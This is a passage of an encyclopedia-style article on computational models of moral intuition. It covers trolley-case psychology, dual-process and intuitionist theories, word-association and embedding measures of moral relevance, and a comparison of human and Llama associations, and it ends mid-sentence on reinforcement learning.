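# Computational Models of Human Moral Intuition

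## What is a moral intuition, and how does modelling one differ from giving an agent an objective?

A computational model of moral intuition is a program that reproduces people's moral reactions to acts and situations. Given a description of an act, or sometimes only a word, it outputs the answer people would probably give, such as that the act is wrong, fine, or worse than another act. Psychologists build such models to test theories of moral judgment, and computer scientists build them so that machines can anticipate what people will accept. The subject overlaps with machine ethics, which tries to bring moral considerations into machines' decisions, although much of machine ethics starts from an ethical theory or a quantity to maximise. The handbook chapter *Computational Approaches to Morality* (2023) traces this work to the empirical study of morality and to philosophical ethics. Most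 of the programs it covers model moral decisions, fewer model judgments, and fewer still model moral emotions.

A moral intuition is a judgment that an act is right or wrong which comes to mind without conscious reasoning. For example, someone on a bus sees a teenager shove past a man on crutches to take the last seat, and thinks "that's wrong" before considering any rules or consequences. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, defines the term similarly and adds that the judgment comes with a feeling of liking or dislike.

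A moral association is a mental or statistical link between a concept and morally loaded concepts. For many non-smokers, the word "cigarette" calls up "disgusting", even though no particular person has done anything. A moral sentiment is a feeling that bears on moral choice, such as guilt, sympathy or aversion to harming others. For example, a woman who forgot a promised visit to her aunt feels guilty and drives over the next evening. Researchers look for associations in texts and word tasks, intuitions in people's answers about cases, and sentiments in what people go on to do.

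The line between moral judgment and taste is hard to draw, and Haidt deliberately defines moral judgment broadly. He includes any evaluation of a person's acts or character against virtues that a culture or subculture treats as obligatory. In some health-conscious circles, that includes judging people for eating cheeseburgers.

### The trolley cases

Much of the research relies on two hypothetical emergencies. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a siding, where it will kill one workman instead. In the footbridge case, the trolley again threatens five, and the bystander is on a bridge over the track beside a very large man. Pushing the man off will stop the trolley and kill him.

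Pulling the lever and pushing the man each kill one person to save five, but people judge them differently. According to *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of trolley judgments in a Nicaraguan farming population, about four-fifths of participants in earlier research approve of pulling the lever and only about half approve of pushing the man. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. The same qualitative pattern appeared in every country, but its strength varied widely.

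Psychologists describe the answers with two terms from philosophy. A utilitarian judgment favours whatever produces the best total consequences for everyone, which here means saving the five. A deontological judgment treats some acts as wrong whatever they achieve, and refusing to push is the standard example. These labels describe people's answers, so someone can make a deontological judgment without ever having heard of deontology.

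### Two accounts of where the verdict comes from

Haidt's social intuitionist model reverses the older view that people weigh harm, rights and fairness before reaching a moral verdict. In his model, intuition produces the verdict directly, and reasoning follows if somebody asks for an explanation. He illustrates this with Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that it was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, and they mention emotional damage, though the story rules it out. Many end up saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Haidt and his colleagues call this moral dumbfounding.

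The model has six links. An intuition causes a judgment, and the judgment sets off a search for supporting reasons. Those reasons, spoken aloud, can trigger new intuitions in a listener. People also shift their judgments towards those of their friends, even if the friends give no reasons. Haidt expects these four links to account for most moral judgments. The other two allow for private reflection. People can reason their way past a weak intuition, or imagine themselves in another person's position and so trigger a competing intuition.

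A program that followed this account would need to produce a verdict quickly from the description of an act, without relying on the reasons people give. Its verdict should often stay the same even if the description states that nobody was harmed. It would also need other people's opinions as an input, so that the same story could yield a different verdict when those opinions differed. If it offered explanations, a separate component should write them after the verdict.

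The main objection is that the evidence is narrow. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, points out that most tests of the model use disgusting acts or induce disgust with foul smells, film clips or bitter drinks. A meta-analysis of more than 50 studies of induced disgust found that it changed moral judgment by about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.11), and the effect disappeared after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. Readers also tend not to believe that the supposedly harmless acts are harmless, so they may have a reason for their judgments. Dumbfounding also varies from case to case. In one experiment that Guglielmo reviews, 68% of participants could not justify treating intended harm as worse than foreseen harm, but only 19% could not justify treating harmful action as worse than harmful omission.

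These problems mostly weaken the claim that emotion drives moral judgment. Guglielmo considers the evidence for quick, intuitive judgment relatively strong. A modeller can therefore still model judgment as quick and intuitive without simulating disgust.

The psychologist Joshua Greene gives reasoning a larger role. His dual-process theory, as stated in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (Greene, 2009), is that automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgments, while controlled, effortful thinking drives characteristically utilitarian ones. Something about pushing a man to his death triggers a strong negative response, which usually outweighs the number of lives saved. Pulling a lever triggers a weaker response, so the number of lives saved determines the judgment. According to Harvard Magazine's *Joshua Greene studies the scientific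 basis for moral decision-making*, he compares moral thinking to a camera with both factory presets and a manual mode.

Some of the early evidence has not held up. In 2001 Greene's group reported that people took longer to approve of acts like pushing than to condemn them, as expected if approval means overriding an emotion. A reanalysis by McGuire and colleagues found that the delay came from a few items in which the harm had no good justification and nearly everyone condemned it quickly. Greene accepted this and bases the theory instead on later work, including an experiment in which a second mental task slowed utilitarian judgments but not deontological ones. In another study, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that matters for emotion, gave about five times as many utilitarian answers as healthy people.

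Other experiments fit less well. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, from 2016, reports utilitarian answers in 48.6% of dilemmas under time pressure and 45.3% after an enforced delay, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Adding a second mental task made no reliable difference either. This does not strictly contradict Greene's result, since his group found an effect on speed and this study counted verdicts, but most programs have to predict verdicts. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, from 2025, still describes the question as open.

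Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue more fundamentally that a researcher can read "push" as a sign of utilitarian reasoning only by assuming that people use just the two processes, that each process always favours the same option, and that neither ever goes wrong. Suppose half of a sample pulls the lever. Half may have used one process and half the other, everyone may have used a single process that goes wrong half the time, or people may have guessed. A researcher cannot tell which from the answers alone. Quinlan and Cohen add that the theory is a verbal description that does not specify how the processes compete, so it yields no exact predictions. If an expected result fails to appear, a researcher can always say that the dilemma did not arouse enough emotion.

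A programmer meets this gap at once, because code has to specify what triggers the emotional response, how strong it is and how it combines with the count of lives. Greene himself remarks that a single system could in principle do the same computations by weighing a few features of the act together with a utilitarian principle. The features he has in mind are serious bodily harm (*h*), a particular victim (*v*), and harm that does not come from deflecting an existing threat (*n*), each scored 1 if present and 0 if absent. One way to write such a rule is to predict approval when

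*u* × (lives saved − lives lost) > *w*₁*h* + *w*₂*v* + *w*₃*n*.

Both trolley cases save four lives on balance, and both involve bodily harm to a particular victim. They differ only in *n*, which is 0 for the lever, which deflects the trolley, and 1 for the push. The rule gives the usual pair of verdicts whenever 4*u* is greater than *w*₁ + *w*₂ but less than *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃. Greene offered the features as a first guess and expected better ones to replace them. Still, the rule shows that a program can match the verdicts without containing two processes, so such a match is weak evidence for the dual-process theory.

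### Utility, reward and value

The *u* in that rule looks like a utility, but "utility" has a stricter meaning in economics and decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that an agent prefers one outcome to another exactly when the preferred outcome has the higher number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that any agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of such a function. The function is a fixed objective when designers specify it in advance and build an agent to maximise it.

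Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from trial and error, separates reward from value. Reward is the signal an agent receives for what has just happened. A value function gives the total reward the agent expects from a state or action. For a state *s* and a policy π, meaning a rule for what to do in each state,

*V*^π(*s*) = E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + … | start in *s*, follow π],

where the *r*'s are the successive rewards and E is the expected value. (Many versions count later rewards for less.) A hungry woman on the pavement outside a bakery gets no reward from the pavement, yet the state has a high value because a bun is a few steps away. An agent can store such values from experience or work them out from a model of the world, a difference that matters for how people acquire their intuitions.

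In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues that a utility function is a poor definition of human values. He was writing about hypothetical AI systems that would learn what people value and act on it, and he thought nobody had said clearly enough what such systems should learn. He objects that a utility function built from choices records what a person picks but not why. He considers this more serious than the fact, which psychologists have long known, that people's choices break the consistency conditions a utility function requires.

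He gives several cases. An addict wants a drug and also wants not to want it, and both desires are hard to represent in a single ranking of options. In a task for young children, the child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Many three-year-olds understand the rule but keep pointing at the tray of five and getting the tray of two. An observer who went by choices alone would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Wanting and liking also depend on different processes in the brain, so a person can have one without the other, and a record of choices does not show which one led to a choice.

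Sotala's most telling example comes from American law, which once gave landowners everything above their land without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. The change did landowners little harm and made air travel possible, but one can see this only by knowing why people cared about owning land, because a preference for unlimited ownership gives no guidance by itself.

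A utility function could rank "free of the craving" above "craving satisfied", because outcomes can include facts about a person's own desires. This does not help with the landowners, because the difficulty there is how to extend a preference to a situation nobody had imagined when the preference formed.

Sotala proposes instead that human values are concepts the brain has come to associate with reward, and that affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feel of a concept, encodes at least part of the brain's value function. If so, affect should change with circumstances, as it does in rats, which normally dislike very salty water but come to like it when their bodies lack salt. Affect should also spread backwards from a bad event to whatever leads up to it, as value does in a learning agent. For example, someone afraid of snakes turns down a trip to the zoo, then grows anxious about any conversation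 in which a zoo might come up. The proposal can also explain why people condemn Haidt's siblings without an argument, since the concept of incest may already carry strong negative affect.

Sotala does not present these parallels as tests. He says the proposal is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. It would not have predicted that less emotional people give more utilitarian answers, and it does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. He also describes his decision to focus on liking rather than wanting as a preliminary conjecture.

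### One case, two programs

Even a perfect account of how the brain encodes value would only describe people, whereas a fixed objective sets what an agent pursues. The footbridge case illustrates this difference.

Jeremy, a 2005 program described in *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), is a maximiser that implements a simple form of utilitarianism. For each available action, the user enters who is affected, roughly how much pleasure or displeasure each person would get, and how likely that is. Jeremy adds up the figures and presents the action with the greatest net pleasure. If the user enters −10 for each death and treats every death as certain, pushing the man scores −10 and standing by scores −50, so the output is to push. If the user adds −5 for the bystander's horror, pushing scores −15, which is still higher than standing by. The switch case, with the same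 deaths, gives the same answer.

A predictor of judgments starts from what people said. Let *p* be the share of people who approve, and let *n* again be 1 when the harm does not come from deflecting a threat. A simple statistical model is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × *n*.

Approval of 80% for the lever gives *a* = ln 4, about 1.39. Approval of 50% for the push makes the right-hand side zero, so *b* is also about 1.39. With two parameters and only two approval rates to fit, the match is automatic. A serious model would have to predict cases it had not seen. For the footbridge, the program predicts that about half of people will approve, but it makes no recommendation.

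The predictor may well contain quantities that look like Jeremy's. The constant *a* could be split into a term for lives saved and a term for harm done, and the first would be a kind of utility. Fitting the model also means minimising the gap between predicted and actual answers, which machine-learning researchers call the loss. A low loss means that the program predicts people's answers well, but not necessarily that those answers are right.

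The two programs differ in what kind of fact would show them to be mistaken. A survey finding that half the public rejects pushing would refute a predictor that had forecast 80%, but Jeremy's designers could reply that half the public is wrong. If a philosopher proved that pushing is obligatory, the predictor would need to change only if the proof changed people's answers.

So the difference depends more on how a program is used than on its code. One could run Jeremy as a psychological model, but it would do badly because it does not distinguish the lever case from the push case. One could also program a robot to choose whichever act the predictor scores highest, which would make predicted approval a fixed objective without changing the predictor's code.

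### Describing judgments and building moral machines

A descriptive model represents what people judge to be right, whereas a normative claim is about what is right. Haidt says that his model is descriptive, and he cites work showing that people who follow their moral intuitions often bring about poor or even disastrous results in public policy and the courts. Guglielmo's review sets aside an early theory of blame because its author meant it as an account of how people should assign blame. Philosophers dispute whether intuitions are any guide to what is right, but a predictive model can be accurate whichever side is correct.

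Designers of moral machines also distinguish top-down from bottom-up designs. Zhong and colleagues, following a classification that Allen, Smit and Wallach proposed in 2005, call a design top-down if it applies an ethical theory or a set of rules to cases, as Jeremy does. A bottom-up design learns from examples of human behaviour or judgment, much as a child learns what is acceptable without being taught a theory. Hybrid designs combine the two. One medical program from 2006 starts with duties such as avoiding harm and respecting a patient's choices, and infers from example cases how to weigh them.

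Top-down models are often normative and bottom-up models often descriptive, and Zhong and colleagues link collections of examples with descriptive ethics. But a top-down model can also be descriptive. If a psychologist writes the weighted trolley rule by hand, for example, the rule still describes how people answer. Similarly, an engineer who trains a program on the verdicts of medical ethicists is working bottom-up, but may hope the program will output what doctors ought to do.

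If a program follows explicit rules, anyone can trace why it reached its answer, but someone has to write down every relevant fact by hand, and few such programs have handled real situations. A program that learns from examples can return a verdict on a case its designers never considered, but they may be unable to explain how it reached that verdict.

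## How can moral judgments be read from word associations?

Some bottom-up models use word associations instead of people's judgments about cases. To find out whether people treat smoking as a moral matter, a researcher can show them the word "smoking" and count how often they reply with words such as "bad". This measures moral associations rather than moral intuitions, so its usefulness for modeling intuitions depends on how closely the two match.

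### The word association task

In a word association task, participants see a cue, such as "cigarette", and give the first word or words that come to mind. Psychologists have used the task since Francis Galton's experiments in the nineteenth century. It suits research on moral intuition because people respond quickly and the instructions do not mention morality.

Most of the moral research uses Small World of Words, an online project. Its English data, from 2011 to 2018, come from about 90,000 people and cover more than 12,000 cues. About 100 people responded to each cue, with up to three words each. Similar collections exist in Dutch and in the Spanish of Argentina and Uruguay, and the project's *Research resources* page lists 2026 additions in German and Slovenian. *Emotions in "the world"*, an analysis of American and Belgian association data, describes how researchers started with an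 initial list of cues and kept adding the most common responses as new cues.

An association database describes a population rather than any one person, because, as *Brands, networks, communities* points out, it pools the responses of hundreds or thousands of people. If a fifth of the responses to "gambling" are moral words, perhaps a fifth of people think of gambling in moral terms, or everyone does so a fifth of the time. Responses also depend on earlier ones, as the title of *Word association task responses prime associations in subsequent trials* states. Someone who has just answered "umbrella" to "parasol" already has rain in mind, and may be more likely to answer "rain" when the next cue is "acid". If the order of cues varies between participants, much of this effect should average out.

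A harder problem is that a response may not express the person's own opinion. A woman who responds to "gambling" with "sin" may think gambling is wrong, or she may be remembering a sermon she disagreed with.

### Moral Foundations Theory and its dictionary

To count moral responses, researchers need a list of moral words, which most take from Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Haidt and colleagues. According to the theory, moral judgments rest on a few intuitive concerns, or foundations, that people share across cultures but weigh differently. Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *Visual moral inference and communication*, summarise the usual five: care (preventing or relieving suffering), fairness (spotting exploitation and cheating), loyalty (making sacrifices for one's group), authority (respecting superiors), and sanctity, or purity (avoiding contamination through rules on sex and food).

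Each foundation has a virtue and a vice, such as loyalty and betrayal. The second version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary lists 2,041 English words under these headings. A word scores 1 on a foundation if it fits the virtue, −1 if it fits the vice and 0 if it has nothing to do with either.

Experts wrote the original Moral Foundations Dictionary. For the later extended version, members of the public marked up 2,995 news articles to show which moral foundations each expressed. The extended dictionary gives 3,270 words a set of probabilities, reflecting how likely each word is to appear in an article that expresses a given foundation. Researchers often use the original dictionary to build a model and the extended one to test it.

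### Scoring a single word

Ramezani and Xu (2024), in *Moral association graph*, proposed a very simple measure. The Moral Association Graph score of a cue is the share of its responses that appear in a moral lexicon. Let *A*(*c*, *t*) be the number of participants who answered cue *c* with word *t*, and let *M* be the lexicon, for which they used 1,705 words from the dictionary. Then

MAG(*c*) = [sum of *A*(*c*, *t*) over responses *t* in *M*] / [sum of *A*(*c*, *t*) over all responses *t*].

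Suppose ten people each give three words they associate with "gossip". The 30 responses are "rumour" (8), "talk" (7), "neighbours" (5), "office" (4), "cruel" (3), "betrayal" (2) and "trust" (1). If the lexicon contains only the last three words, the score is (3 + 2 + 1) / 30 = 0.2. The formula has no parameters to fit, and anyone can see which responses count towards the score.

The score measures how morally charged a word is, not whether the thing it describes is right or wrong. An association with "trust" raises the score as much as an association with "cruel", so "helping" and "killing" can both score high.

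The same data can suggest why a word has moral associations. Ramezani and Xu linked two responses whenever one participant had given both, then looked for the responses closest to the moral words. For "cigarette" these included "cancer", "unhealthy", "stink" and "dirty", which fits earlier psychological work on how perceived harm and disgust turned smoking into a moral issue. There is no definitive list of reasons to check these results against, so Ramezani and Xu compared them with keywords from GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. On average, only 15% of the 25 words their method retrieved for each cue were among GPT-4's keywords, though the figure for a text-based alternative was just 4%.

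### How well the score matches people's answers

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries for their views on issues such as abortion. Ramezani and Xu rescaled the answers from 0, for issues people treat as morally neutral, to 1, for issues on which they take a strong moral position. They then compared these figures with the association scores for the United States, the Netherlands, and Argentina and Uruguay. Only GPT-4 did better than the association score, which outperformed GPT-3.5 and two methods based on word and sentence vectors.

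That is a good result for a formula that involves no training. But the survey covers few issues, and only those that were also cues could be compared, so each correlation rests on few data points. The score did worst in Spanish, possibly because Ramezani and Xu produced the Spanish lexicon with Google Translate, which does not distinguish the dialect of Argentina and Uruguay. Language models also vary a great deal on this survey. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2025) found that many earlier or smaller models produced scores that were almost uncorrelated with people's answers.

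The extended dictionary allows a test on far more words, but the correlations are small. They range from 0.21 for loyalty to 0.30 for authority when each foundation is tested separately. When all five are pooled, the correlation is 0.199 for the association score and 0.20 for GPT-3.5, so neither has an advantage. A correlation of 0.3 means one ranking accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other, and a correlation of 0.2 means about 4%. The correlations may be small partly because the extended dictionary records which words appear in morally loaded news, and a word can appear there without being morally loaded itself.

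Ramezani and Xu also averaged the scores of the words in a text to predict whether annotators labelled it moral. The correlation was 0.48 for Reddit posts, 0.28 for tweets and 0.24 for short statements of social norms. GPT-4 did worse on all three, with 0.38, 0.21 and 0.19. An older method that measures how close a text's words are to moral words in a vector space did about as well as the association score.

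### Spreading values through a network

The score above uses only direct responses. If people answer "birth" to "mother" and "life" to "birth", but never "life" to "mother", the link between the first and last words is lost. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, therefore treat all the cues as one network and let moral values spread through it. Their seed set consists of the 626 dictionary words that are also cues. Each begins with its dictionary value on each foundation, and every other word begins at 0. In each round, the values change according to

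*F*(*t*+1) = *α* *S* *F*(*t*) + (1 − *α*) *F*(0).

*F*(*t*) holds the value of every word after *t* rounds, and *F*(0) holds the seed values. *S* contains the strengths of the links. The strength of a link is the number of people who made it divided by the square root of the product of the two words' totals, where a word's total counts all its links. This stops words with many links from dominating. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of a word's value comes from its neighbours and how much from its own seed value.

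In an example network of three words, 16 people link "mother" with "birth" and 9 link "birth" with "life". The totals are 16 for "mother", 25 for "birth" and 9 for "life". The first link has strength 16 / √(16 × 25) = 0.8 and the second has strength 9 / √(25 × 9) = 0.6. "Mother" is the only seed, with a value of 1 on care, and *α* is 0.5.

| | mother | birth | life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
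| Round 1 | 0.5 × (0.8 × 0) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0) = 0.4 | 0.5 × (0.6 × 0) = 0 |
| Round 2 | 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.4) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.66 | 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0) = 0.2 | 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.12 |

"Life" first gets a value in the second round, through "birth". After many rounds, the three values settle at about 0.61, 0.27 and 0.08. With *α* at 0.75, they settle at about 0.46, 0.34 and 0.15, so a higher *α* carries more of the seed's value to distant words.

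On the extended dictionary, spreading values through the human network raised the pooled correlation from 0.20 to 0.28, which still accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Care improved most, from 0.29 to 0.47. Authority reached only 0.19, lower than with the simple score. Xiang and colleagues list the simple score's results for authority and loyalty the opposite way round from Ramezani and Xu. Authority is worse on either version, but loyalty is worse only on theirs.

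### Comparing people with Llama

Xiang and colleagues built the second network to study Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Researchers usually test a model's moral views with a questionnaire, but the wording can change the answers, and the questionnaire may have been in the training data. Word associations make the moral purpose of the test less obvious. Xiang and colleagues gave Llama the same instructions and cues as the human participants, repeating each cue 100 times, and adjusted the randomness of its output until the responses were about as varied and as consistent as people's.

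Llama's most common response to a moral cue was nearly always one that people had also given, as were just under 80% of its ten most common responses. After the values had spread, the human and Llama networks had similar words at the positive end, many of them religious, such as "church" and "priest", but differed at the negative end. The most negative words included "disgusting", "vomit" and "traitor" in the human network, and "betrayal", "prejudice" and "discrimination" in Llama's. People's distinctive responses to "vomit" included "gross", "smell" and "green", while Llama's included "hangover" and "poisoning".

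People's responses to strongly negative words were also more emotional and concrete than Llama's. For the 50 most negative words on fairness, 24% of human responses named something one can see, touch or otherwise sense, compared with 12% of Llama's. Xiang and colleagues attribute the gap to people's physical and emotional experience, which a model trained on text lacks. This is plausible, but the study tested one small model and did not vary its training, so it cannot rule out other causes.

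Some of the differences are hard to interpret as moral views. "Abortion" and "immigrant" were more positive in Llama's network, while "jail", "bees", "air" and "snob" were more positive in the human one. The result for "snob" probably doesn't mean that people approve of snobs. A word's value depends on everything near it in the network, including words unrelated to morality.

Llama's network also matched the extended dictionary slightly better than the human network did, at 0.29 against 0.28. Xiang and colleagues suggest this is because both the dictionary and Llama derive from text. If so, the test favours models that reproduce how people write over those that reproduce how people react.

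### Reconstructing how words became moralised

Word associations can change when something acquires moral significance, a process psychologists call moralisation. Their standard example is smoking. Ramezani and Xu found a short-term case in the Spanish data, which were collected partly before and partly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Among words whose moral associations had grown, pandemic-related words such as "protocol" had changed more than unrelated words such as "rain". The evidence is modest (p = 0.04), but both sets of responses came from real participants.

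Nobody collected word associations from Americans in the 1850s. To study longer periods, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026), in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, estimate from old texts what people would have said. Their framework, HistMoral, produces two numbers for each word. Moral relevance is the share of moral responses, as before. Moral polarity shows whether those responses are favourable. If *P* of a cue's *T* responses are morally positive and *N* are morally negative, then

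polarity = 1/2 + (*P* − *N*) / 2*T*.

The invented responses to "gossip" included one positive word and five negative ones, so its polarity is 1/2 + (1 − 5) / 60, or about 0.43. This is close to the neutral value of 0.5, even though most of the moral responses were negative, because *T* includes the 24 neutral responses.

The researchers first calculated these scores from modern associations. They then recorded which words tend to appear next to each other in recent American texts, and used BERT, a language model from 2018, to represent each word's typical contexts as a list of numbers. They trained a neural network to predict the modern scores from this material. Finally, they gave the network the same kind of material from earlier decades, back to the 1850s, and used its output to estimate the scores at that time.

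For modern words kept out of the training, the network's estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.67 for relevance and 0.68 for polarity. These correlations are much higher than those with the extended dictionary, but the target is different. The network was both trained and tested on association scores, so the result does not show that either kind of score matches moral judgments.

The reconstructed histories are often plausible. Disease words score high on moral relevance and have risen since the 1850s, while supernatural beings such as gods and devils have declined. Countries and alliances score slightly higher in wartime. "Axis" peaks in the 1940s, during the war against the Axis powers, and again in the 2000s, perhaps because President George W. Bush spoke of an "axis of evil". Because the method tracks words, a score may change when a word comes to refer to something else. The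 disease result is also ambiguous. Care is one of the moral foundations, so "cholera" could score high because people associate it with suffering, even if they blame nobody for it.

The larger uncertainty is whether the relation between texts and associations in the 2000s also held in the 1850s. The estimates assume it did, and no data exist to check this. BERT was trained mainly on Wikipedia and a collection of books, so it may assign modern meanings to old sentences. Ramezani and colleagues note that editorial policy and genre affect what gets into print, and that their descriptive results do not show what caused any change.

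### Moral scores from text alone

HistMoral combines human associations with text embeddings. An embedding represents a word or sentence as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Texts with related meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, and equals 1 when they are the same. Some earlier researchers took moral scores directly from embeddings, without using human associations.

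The Moral Choice Machine, which Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues, in *The Moral Choice Machine* (2019), introduced, puts an action into a question such as "Should I murder people?" If **q**, **a** and **b** are the embeddings of the question, of "Yes, I should" and of "No, I should not", then

bias = cos(**a**, **q**) − cos(**b**, **q**).

The program averages this over ten forms of question. Jentzsch and colleagues tested it on 50 verbs with strongly positive associations ("Dos") and 50 with strongly negative ones ("Don'ts"). The Dos averaged −0.007 and the Don'ts −0.369, a clear difference, although the dividing line was near −0.2 rather than zero. The bias correlated at 0.73 with a simpler score for each verb. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because both scores came from text and the researchers had picked verbs from the two extremes.

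The scores track morality only loosely. The Dos included "brunch" and "sightsee", which are pleasant but not moral obligations. "Damage" scored worse than "murder". "Exculpate", which means to clear someone of blame, was among the Don'ts because it occurs in discussions of wrongdoing. When Jentzsch and colleagues asked what to put in the toaster, "my hamster" scored 0.39, not far below "old pizza" at 0.49, while "bread" scored 0.62.

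In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) replaced the two answers with a "moral direction". They used a version of BERT that represents whole sentences to embed questions about selected verbs, such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help". They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these embeddings varied most. A phrase's score is its position along that direction. The scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online.

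These are strong correlations, but individual phrases can still go badly wrong. All the scores below run from −1 to 1.

| Phrase | Moral direction | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

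The method distinguishes killing time from killing people, which a score for "kill" alone could not do, but it scores eating meat the same as stealing. The result also depends on the starting verbs. When Schramowski and colleagues chose verbs at random, the correlation with people's answers was moderate at best, and for some sets of verbs it disappeared. The direction therefore comes partly from the researchers' choice of verbs, which drew on the earlier machine's results, and not from the text alone.

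In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2023), Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues gave the method a harder test in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. It worked well on the original short phrases in all five languages, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.86. They then examined film subtitles that had scored very differently from their translations. In a multilingual model, the German for "I'll strangle you" scored 0.90, and "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") scored 0.65, probably because *Gift* looks like the English word for a present. In English, "Traitors ... like you!" scored 0.72, probably because "like you" usually expresses affection. These errors are not typical, because Hämmerl and colleagues chose the largest disagreements, but they show that a method with high correlations on short phrases can still misjudge ordinary sentences.

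The same team gave the models a questionnaire on the five foundations. Scores differed between languages, but these differences did not match those between people in different countries. The researchers had to remove words such as "not" and "never" from the questions before the answers made sense.

### What associations leave out

Many moral judgments depend on who did what to whom. "The nurse poisoned the thief" and "The thief poisoned the nurse" contain the same words, so any method that averages word scores gives them the same result. Negation causes a similar problem. "She did not steal the money" contains "steal", and "not" has no moral associations that could reverse the score.

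Xie, Hirst and Xu (2020), in *Contextualized moral inference*, measured how much accuracy such methods lose by ignoring word order and context. They tested programs on sorting 500 short descriptions of behaviour into ten categories, such as charitable and uncharitable. Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Averaging the embeddings of all the words gave 13%, using only the main verb gave 30%, and using sentence embeddings, which take account of word order and context, gave 48%. Even the best program classed refusing to serve a badly dressed customer as charitable, apparently because it failed to account for the "not" in the opening words, "Not offering service".

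Intention and excuse are even harder to read from word associations, because they often depend on facts that no single word carries. A man who takes his neighbour's car because his daughter is bleeding has an excuse, but the separate associations of "take", "car" and "bleeding" do not capture it. Trolley cases present the same difficulty, because the associations of "lever" and "push" do not show whether an act deflects a threat or creates a new one.

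Sentence embeddings seem to do better here. Schramowski and colleagues used the moral direction to choose the more acceptable of two similar statements, and it was right for 84% of 966 pairs. Some pairs differed only in the reason for an act. One compared hiding during a game of hide-and-seek with hiding from a partner after cheating on her. But the second statement contains "cheated", so the method could choose correctly without understanding the reason. Models trained on sentences labeled with moral judgments have a better chance of learning such distinctions.

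Words leave out some of what people react to. When Zhu and colleagues predicted people's moral ratings of photographs, captions accounted for 43% of the variation on average, compared with 63% for the images. A computer wrote the captions, so better ones might narrow the gap.

### The choice of lexicon

A count of moral words also depends on which words the researcher regards as moral. Ramezani and Xu tested this indirectly by replacing the moral lexicon with a smaller list of emotion words while keeping the same formula and associations. The correlation with moral labels fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for Reddit posts and from 0.28 to 0.11 for tweets. The shorter list may explain some of the drop, but the result suggests that the moral words contribute more than emotion.

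Small edits to the dictionary also affect the scores. The dictionary lists "war" as a loyalty virtue, so Ramezani and colleagues checked its entries against ratings of how pleasant each word is and moved "war" to the negative side. They also deleted 13 words that people often use without any moral meaning, including "mother", "family", "clean" and "order". Suppose that 30 responses to "kitchen" include "clean" four times, "mother" three times and no other dictionary words. "Kitchen" would score 7/30, or 0.23, with the unedited dictionary, making it more morally charged than "gossip", but 0 with the edited one. Xiang and colleagues, however, use "mother" as a seed word to illustrate their method.

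Neither choice is clearly a mistake. "Mother" does suggest care, but it also often appears in talk about kitchens. Changing the pleasantness of entries pulls moral polarity towards simple liking and disliking, which is a problem because a duty such as visiting a dying relative can be unpleasant and still be right.

The theory behind the dictionary is disputed. Hämmerl and colleagues cite critics who doubt that the foundations are innate and consider the choice of five contrived. Others have proposed splitting fairness into equality (equal shares) and proportionality (shares according to contribution). A single fairness score does not distinguish someone who thinks of "equal pay" from someone who thinks of "fair reward", although they may disagree about who should get what. People could revise the seed words and their values by hand, but they would first have to agree on what counts as moral.

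## How do people come to have the moral intuitions they have?

Word associations and verdicts on trolley cases reflect attitudes people already have, but psychologists disagree about where those attitudes come from. In some models, people learn them from the consequences of their own acts, and in others from watching how relatives and neighbours treat people. According to one prominent theory, the basic moral principles are innate.

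### Two ways of learning from consequences

Reinforcement learning offers two ways to estimate how good an action is. A model-based learner uses a causal model of where each action leads and how much reward each state brings. It searches through possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest expected total reward. Its choices are flexible because it can revise its plan as soon as the model changes, but the number of sequences to search grows very quickly.

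A model-free learner stores one number for each action in each situation, and picks the action with the highest number. The number is a cached value, and nothing in it records what the action leads to. After each outcome, the learner corrects the value by a fraction of the prediction error, which is the gap between the reward it received and the value it had stored:

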